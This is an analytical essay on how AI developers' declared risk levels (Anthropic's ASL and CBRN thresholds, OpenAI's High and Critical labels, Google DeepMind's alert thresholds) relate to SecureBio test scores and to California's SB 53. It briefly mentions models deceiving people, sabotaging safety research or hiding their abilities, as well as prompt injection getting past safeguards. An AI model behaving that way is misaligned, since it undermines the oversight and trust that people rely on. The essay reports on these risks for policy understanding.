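Anthropic still described version 2.2 of the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. It removed this language from version 3.0 in February 2026. Semafor reports that one Anthropic executive saw no sense in making "unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace of development.

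The old pledge was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund point out that a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. The new policy keeps a narrower promise to delay, mainly for models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. The promise applies if Anthropic has a clear lead or if all its relevant competitors can make a strong case for their own safety. Anthropic later clarified that it can still pause in other circumstances.

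Dropping the pledge makes it easier for Anthropic to admit that a model has crossed a threshold, because the admission can no longer force the company to stop. This should make Anthropic more candid. Its "likely crossed" finding for Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced six weeks after version 3.0 took effect, is consistent with that. But Mythos Preview was also much more capable than Opus 4, so the more candid wording may only reflect stronger evidence.

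This frankness makes a declaration less effective. Williams and Freund argue that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and that a report admitting to unacceptable risk while defending the release won't get the same reaction. They still prefer the new policy on balance, because they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. thezvi is more critical, and objects mainly that the new policy sets no conditions Anthropic must meet before releasing a model.

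For biological weapons, the change is smaller than it sounds because Anthropic still promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3. Its obligations shrink most at higher levels, where security against state attackers is now only a recommendation for the whole industry.

### When a level has legal consequences

In May 2025, as Perrigo noted, a company that broke its own safety policy risked only its reputation. California's SB 53 changed this in January 2026. According to Nolan, the law requires major AI companies to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and it prohibits misleading statements about whether they comply. The frameworks must cover catastrophic risks, defined as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Penalties could reach millions of dollars.

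Within weeks, a watchdog called the Midas Project made the first prominent complaint, claiming that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity without the safeguards that OpenAI's framework calls for at that level. Those safeguards are meant to prevent models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards are necessary only if a model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the model's safety report. Based on expert judgment and indirect tests, OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated such autonomy, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure it.

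Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and didn't find them ambiguous. The Midas Project added that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced model had already led benchmarks for autonomous work. In February, the California Attorney General's office declined to confirm or deny an investigation, and no ruling appears to have followed.

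OpenAI placed the burden of proof differently for cybersecurity and long-range autonomy. It declared the model High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that level out, but it left out the extra safeguards because nobody had shown that the model had long-range autonomy. If OpenAI had also required itself to rule out autonomy, it would probably have needed those safeguards, because its tests were so uncertain.

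The case also shows how the law could discourage precaution. If OpenAI had rated GPT-5.3-Codex below High, the Midas Project would have had no grounds for this complaint. Declaring a level creates duties that a court may enforce, and a company with a borderline model can avoid them by rating it below the threshold. The law does make it riskier to hide that a model has clearly crossed a threshold, because the company would be breaking its framework and might also have to mislead people about it. But most of the 2025 designations were borderline cases, where this deterrent is weakest.

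SB 53 also gives companies a reason to promise less. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, describes the law's minimum as adopting a safety plan of the company's choice, changing it when necessary, and not violating it or lying about it. Under that description, a company could probably make a change like Anthropic's to ASL-3 as long as it published the change first. thezvi wonders whether Anthropic now sets "public goals" instead of firm commitments to avoid violating SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act. Anthropic presents its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and handles its legal duties in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so violating the policy wouldn't necessarily break the law.

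Anthropic says the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act also require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. Williams and Freund add that SB 53 requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk and that the EU code calls for "Safety and Security Reports". Regular reports could weaken the incentive to avoid declaring a high level, because a developer would have to explain the risks of a borderline model either way.

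## What goes wrong when models are ranked by declared level

Ranking AI models by declared level to see which are most dangerous can give a different order from ranking them by test scores. For biology in summer 2025, GPT-5 would rank first by declared level, because OpenAI treated it as High. o3, which OpenAI had rated below High, and Grok 4, which has no declared level, would rank below it. SecureBio's test scores put the three models in a different order.

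### One ranking worked through

All three models took four of SecureBio's tests, on virology (text questions only), human pathogens, molecular biology and rare biological knowledge. The averages below come from the scores in OpenAI's *GPT-5*, the web version of the model's system card.

| Model | Declared level | Mean of the four tests | Mean for the helpful-only version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | High | 48.8% | 44.6% |
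| o3 | below High | 49.1% | 43.7% |
| Grok 4 | none | 46.6% | – |

o3 is 0.3 points ahead of GPT-5, which is too little to matter. SecureBio ran each test ten times, and the variation between runs alone gives this difference a standard error of about 0.6 points. With the helpful-only versions, GPT-5 is 0.9 points ahead. The two models are effectively tied.

A simple mean is crude because it gives a point on ordinary laboratory methods the same weight as a point on dangerous pathogens, and because some of the tests are harder than others. Different weights can also change the order. World Class Biology, the test of rare knowledge, makes up a quarter of the mean. If it made up more than about 30%, with the other three tests sharing the rest equally, GPT-5 would move ahead of o3. Grok 4 would pass GPT-5 only if World Class Biology's share were below about 4%.

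The mean is still good enough to check the ranking by level. The scores of o3 and GPT-5 stay within 4 points of each other whatever weight World Class Biology gets, so they don't justify putting GPT-5 in a higher class. Grok 4's mean is about 2 points below GPT-5's only because of World Class Biology, so the difference isn't evidence of a general gap.

### Mistakes in reading a level

Ranking GPT-5 above o3 because of its higher declared level treats the difference in level as a jump in capability. OpenAI probably required less evidence of danger by the time it rated GPT-5, and a list sorted by level doesn't show that change.

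Google DeepMind's levels can mislead in the other direction. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the company's alert threshold for biological and chemical risk in August 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro is below that threshold, even in its Deep Think mode. But Gemini 3.1 Pro was the first model to beat every expert on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), so it is unlikely to know less virology than the older model. Google DeepMind may have moved the threshold, as its framework allows, or other evidence, including preliminary results from an outside laboratory trial, may have reassured the company.

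Another mistake is to read a missing level as low capability. Grok 4 has no declared level, but xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) names the model's "expert-level biology capabilities" as the company's area of highest concern and says they "significantly exceed human expert baselines". Ranking Grok 4 last because it has no level would ignore its developer's warning.

A level can also be missing for other reasons. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so Claude Mythos Preview couldn't have a cyber level, however it performed in tests. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of biological or cyber risk testing for DeepSeek V4. A company without levels doesn't necessarily test for fewer risks. For example, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers harmful manipulation, which isn't one of the three areas OpenAI tracks.

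Risk levels from different companies don't form one scale, even when the words match. OpenAI treats GPT-5.5 as "High" in biology and chemistry, and Meta rated its model Muse Spark "high risk" in the same area. OpenAI's level describes the model before safeguards and doesn't change when they are added, while Meta's rating falls to "moderate or lower" once its safeguards are working. A ranking could therefore place Muse Spark equal to GPT-5.5 or below it, depending on which of Meta's two ratings is used.

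GPT-5.5's "High" label sounds much worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro's "below the alert threshold", yet both models were among the best ever tested on the VCT. Nobody can convert one company's scale into the other's. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) found no clear mapping between OpenAI's thresholds and specific tests or numbers, and it describes Google DeepMind's thresholds for weapons and cyber as qualitative too.

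Finally, the model with the higher declared level may be less dangerous to the public because it has better safeguards. When SecureBio gave the released version of GPT-5 its practical and long-form biology tasks, the model refused every prompt. The helpful-only version did well on several of the same tasks. Both versions have essentially the same ability, but the public could use only the one that refused.

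DeepSeek V4, an open-weight model, came out in spring 2026, well over six months after GPT-5. Given SecureBio's estimate of how far open-weight models lag, it is probably at least as capable as GPT-5. Users can also remove its safeguards. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, describe techniques for making open-weight models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but report that fewer than 100 training examples can undo the unlearning.

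A ranking by level would still treat GPT-5 as the greater danger, although it would probably be less useful to someone looking for help with a weapon. Even on closed models, attackers given ten attempts could get past some safeguards about half the time. That figure is for prompt injection, which uses specially written inputs to get around a model's safeguards, and not for weapons filters.

### Penalties for testing and openness

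The table below compares developers' findings on biological and chemical risk with the grades the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave the developers for risk assessment. The grades run from A+ to F.

| Model | Developer's finding | Developer's grade |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | High, below Critical | C+ |
| Muse Spark | "high risk" before safeguards, "moderate or lower" with them | D+ |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | hard to be confident about CB-1, CB-2 not crossed | C+ |
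| Gemini 3.1 Pro | below the alert threshold | C+ |
| Grok 4.1 | no level assigned | D− |
| DeepSeek V4 | no finding published | F |

If readers took a missing level to mean low danger, Grok 4.1 and DeepSeek V4 would look safest, even though their developers have the two lowest grades in the table. The grades show that outsiders have less evidence about these two models than about the others, but not that the models are more dangerous.

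A ranking by declared level could penalize Meta for publishing more. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) found no risk classification or description of methods for Meta's earlier model, Llama 4. For Muse Spark, Meta published its tests and wrote that it could not rule out that the model would contribute substantially to its threat scenarios. A ranking by level would therefore move Meta from the safe end of the list to the dangerous end. Muse Spark may well be more capable than Llama 4, but part of the change comes from disclosure. In the index of company practices, by contrast, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth.

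Running more kinds of tests also gives a developer more chances to find something worrying. Suppose a model is below the threshold, but each test has a 10% chance of raising a false alarm. A developer that runs five independent tests then has a 41% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.9⁵). A sensible developer wouldn't declare a level because of a single alarm, but it would have more to explain than a company that tested less.

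If customers or governments ranked models by declared level, companies would have another reason to avoid tests, especially expensive ones such as human uplift trials. Anthropic was the only company with such a trial in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 comparison. The result counted against Claude Opus 4, while competing models had no such result. By summer 2026, the institute's reviewers found no company running these trials on the flagship models they assessed.

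Ranking models by declared level also penalizes cautious developers. If two companies have the same evidence and only one requires danger to be ruled out, that company's model ranks as more dangerous. The other company could then advertise its model as the safer choice. One of the index's reviewers already worries about "safety-washing", in which companies present their products as safer than the alternatives even though they differ only marginally on the largest risks.

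### A high level as a mark of good practice

Some readers make the opposite mistake and treat a high level as proof that the developer is responsible. A company that declares High or ASL-3 has committed itself to safeguards that others may not have, but the level doesn't show how well those safeguards work. Anthropic's filters had a long gap for some contractor traffic while ASL-3 was in force, and GPT-5.6 Sol, though declared High in biology, was far from the strictest model in SecureBio's refusal test.

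The level declared for a finished product also leaves out problems in how the company makes decisions and schedules outside testing. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute criticized OpenAI because its leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI also told the institute that outside testers finished their work only after broad use inside the company had gone on for some time.

The index's web summary, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the review panel, as saying companies have "backed away from earlier commitments" to match safeguards to capability. His criticism covers companies that declare high risk levels. xAI received a failing grade overall, although Grok 4.6 did well on LatchBio's test of hidden biological hazards. Filters, company practices and declared levels can each be good or bad regardless of the others, so readers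 have to check each one.

### How journalists and analysts use levels

ChatGPT agent was the first product OpenAI treated as High in biology and chemistry, and some press reports inferred too much from that level. Nolan's *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025) states this ability as fact in its headline and adds that the classification "means the model can provide meaningful assistance" to novices. Nolan presents OpenAI's definition of High as a finding about the model.

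Further down in the same article, Boaz Barak of OpenAI acknowledges that the company could not be certain the agent would let a novice do serious harm with biology, and OpenAI calls the classification precautionary. But someone who saw only the headline would believe that OpenAI had confirmed the danger. Barak made this misreading easier by also saying that "the risk is very real".

Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) is more careful in its text than in its title, and rightly says only that the agent "might raise the risk of bioterror". But it also calls the agent "the more scientifically knowledgeable model", which OpenAI's tests and SecureBio's small virology sample don't support. The agent knew about as much as o3 but was better at searching for and combining sources.

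Policy documents have used the levels more accurately. In the 2026 edition of their safety report, Bengio and colleagues describe the designations of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 as a "precautionary approach" and report those of Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think with similar care. They discuss the three companies together without ranking their models. They infer that developers added safeguards under uncertainty, and the evidence supports that.

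The Future of Life Institute's table from November 2025 is easier to misuse. Its "Safety Framework Classification" field lists "High" for GPT-5 and "None" for Grok 4. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it lists the thresholds Anthropic tested for, not the level Anthropic chose. The institute doesn't rank models by these entries, but a reader who did would be mixing declared levels, missing levels and descriptions of tests.

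Indices of company practices reflect reviewers' judgments of how well each company handles risk. Anthropic came first in the institute's summer 2026 index, with 2.66 points on a scale that runs to 4.3, but this doesn't mean that Claude models are the least capable of causing harm. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the scores "are not certifications of how safely individual models perform in production". The institute says it can't verify companies' claims and has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice.

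Stelling and colleagues score only the commitments in companies' written policies. The scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. They reflect whether a commitment is present, not how good it is, so Anthropic's 34% can't be used to judge what any Claude model can do.

Trackers that compare models use test scores. TakeoverBench tracks biological capability with the VCT because several major developers use that test. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, shows capability and safety separately on its dashboard. The center's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* reports that Gemini 3 Pro led on nearly all general capability tests but trailed other leading models in safety, while Claude Opus 4.5 was close behind in capability and first in safety. Ranking models by declared level would mix capability with safety.

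None of these indices, trackers or policy documents ranks models by declared level. The mistakes are more common in headlines and casual comparisons, where people draw the same conclusions without writing out a ranking.

### What levels are good for

Within one company, levels broadly follow capability over time. Claude Opus 4 had a higher level than Claude Sonnet 4 and was more capable. OpenAI's move from High to Critical in cybersecurity came with a large measured gain. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are exceptions, so a change of level still needs to be checked against the scores.

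Developers also have evidence that outsiders don't. OpenAI's tacit knowledge questions are unpublished, and Meta ran its most sensitive tests on an isolated computer cluster. Companies can test models without safeguards, while outsiders often run into refusals, as SecureBio did with Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4. A company's declared level may therefore reflect results that would never appear in a public comparison.

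How much a reader can learn from a declared or missing level depends on how readily the company declares levels. Suppose a cautious company declares a level for 90% of models that have crossed a threshold and for 40% of those that haven't. A reader who starts with a 10% estimate that a new model has crossed it would raise that estimate to 20% if the company declares the level, and lower it to about 2% if it doesn't. If a company never declares levels, the estimate stays at 10%. A missing level is reassuring only if the company would probably have declared one for a model that had crossed the threshold.

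A declared level is most reliable as a guide to which safeguards should apply. In its August 2026 update on GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI says that because it treats both models as High, both have the safeguards described in the GPT-5.6 system card. A customer can look up those safeguards without knowing whether either model has crossed the threshold.

Even then, the reader needs the developer's current documents. *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans*, a summary of the policies as they stood in 2025, says that Critical models "trigger a pause in development". OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra Critical in September 2026 and began releasing it two days later, after deciding that its safeguards were sufficient. Someone relying on the summary would have expected OpenAI to pause development.

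### How to read a designation

A reader can avoid most of these mistakes by checking five things:

1. Policy and threshold: which version of the policy applied, and what ability does the threshold describe?
2. Finding: did the developer rule the threshold in, fail to rule it out, rule it out, or not test for it?
3. Shared test: how did the model score on a test that other developers' models also took, with the same questions and format?
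4. Elicitation: did testers use a version without refusals, and how hard did they try to get its best performance?
5. Safeguards: what protects the version that people can actually use, and does it cover all of them?

Elicitation can differ even when the same laboratory tests every model. OpenAI gave SecureBio suggestions for bringing out GPT-5.6 Sol's full ability, although SecureBio kept control of its methods. A model tested without its developer's advice might score lower for that reason alone.

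Applied to Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4, the procedure gives the following results for 2025:

| Check | Claude Opus 4 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and threshold | version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, CBRN-3 | no capability level declared |
| Finding | CBRN-3 not ruled out, ASL-4 ruled out | biology and chemistry tested but not rated, radiological and nuclear risks untested |
| Shared test | above the expert average on the VCT, but refusals spoil later comparisons | 45.8% on the text-only VCT, against 46.0% for GPT-5 |
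| Elicitation | versions without safeguards, several snapshots, a trial with people | ten runs per question set at SecureBio |
| Safeguards | ASL-3, with a gap in the filters for some contractors | safety training and a system prompt in August, filters on all products by September |

Anthropic saw enough to be worried about Opus 4, couldn't settle whether the model had crossed the threshold, and applied strong but incomplete protections. Grok 4 did about as well as GPT-5 on written virology questions, but xAI never said whether this amounted to a dangerous capability. Grok 4's score of 45.8% may be too low, since xAI reported a higher score for a weaker model.

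The table doesn't show which of the two models is more capable in biology. Testing helpful-only versions of both on the same questions would provide better evidence, and a laboratory trial with novices would show whether any difference mattered in practice.
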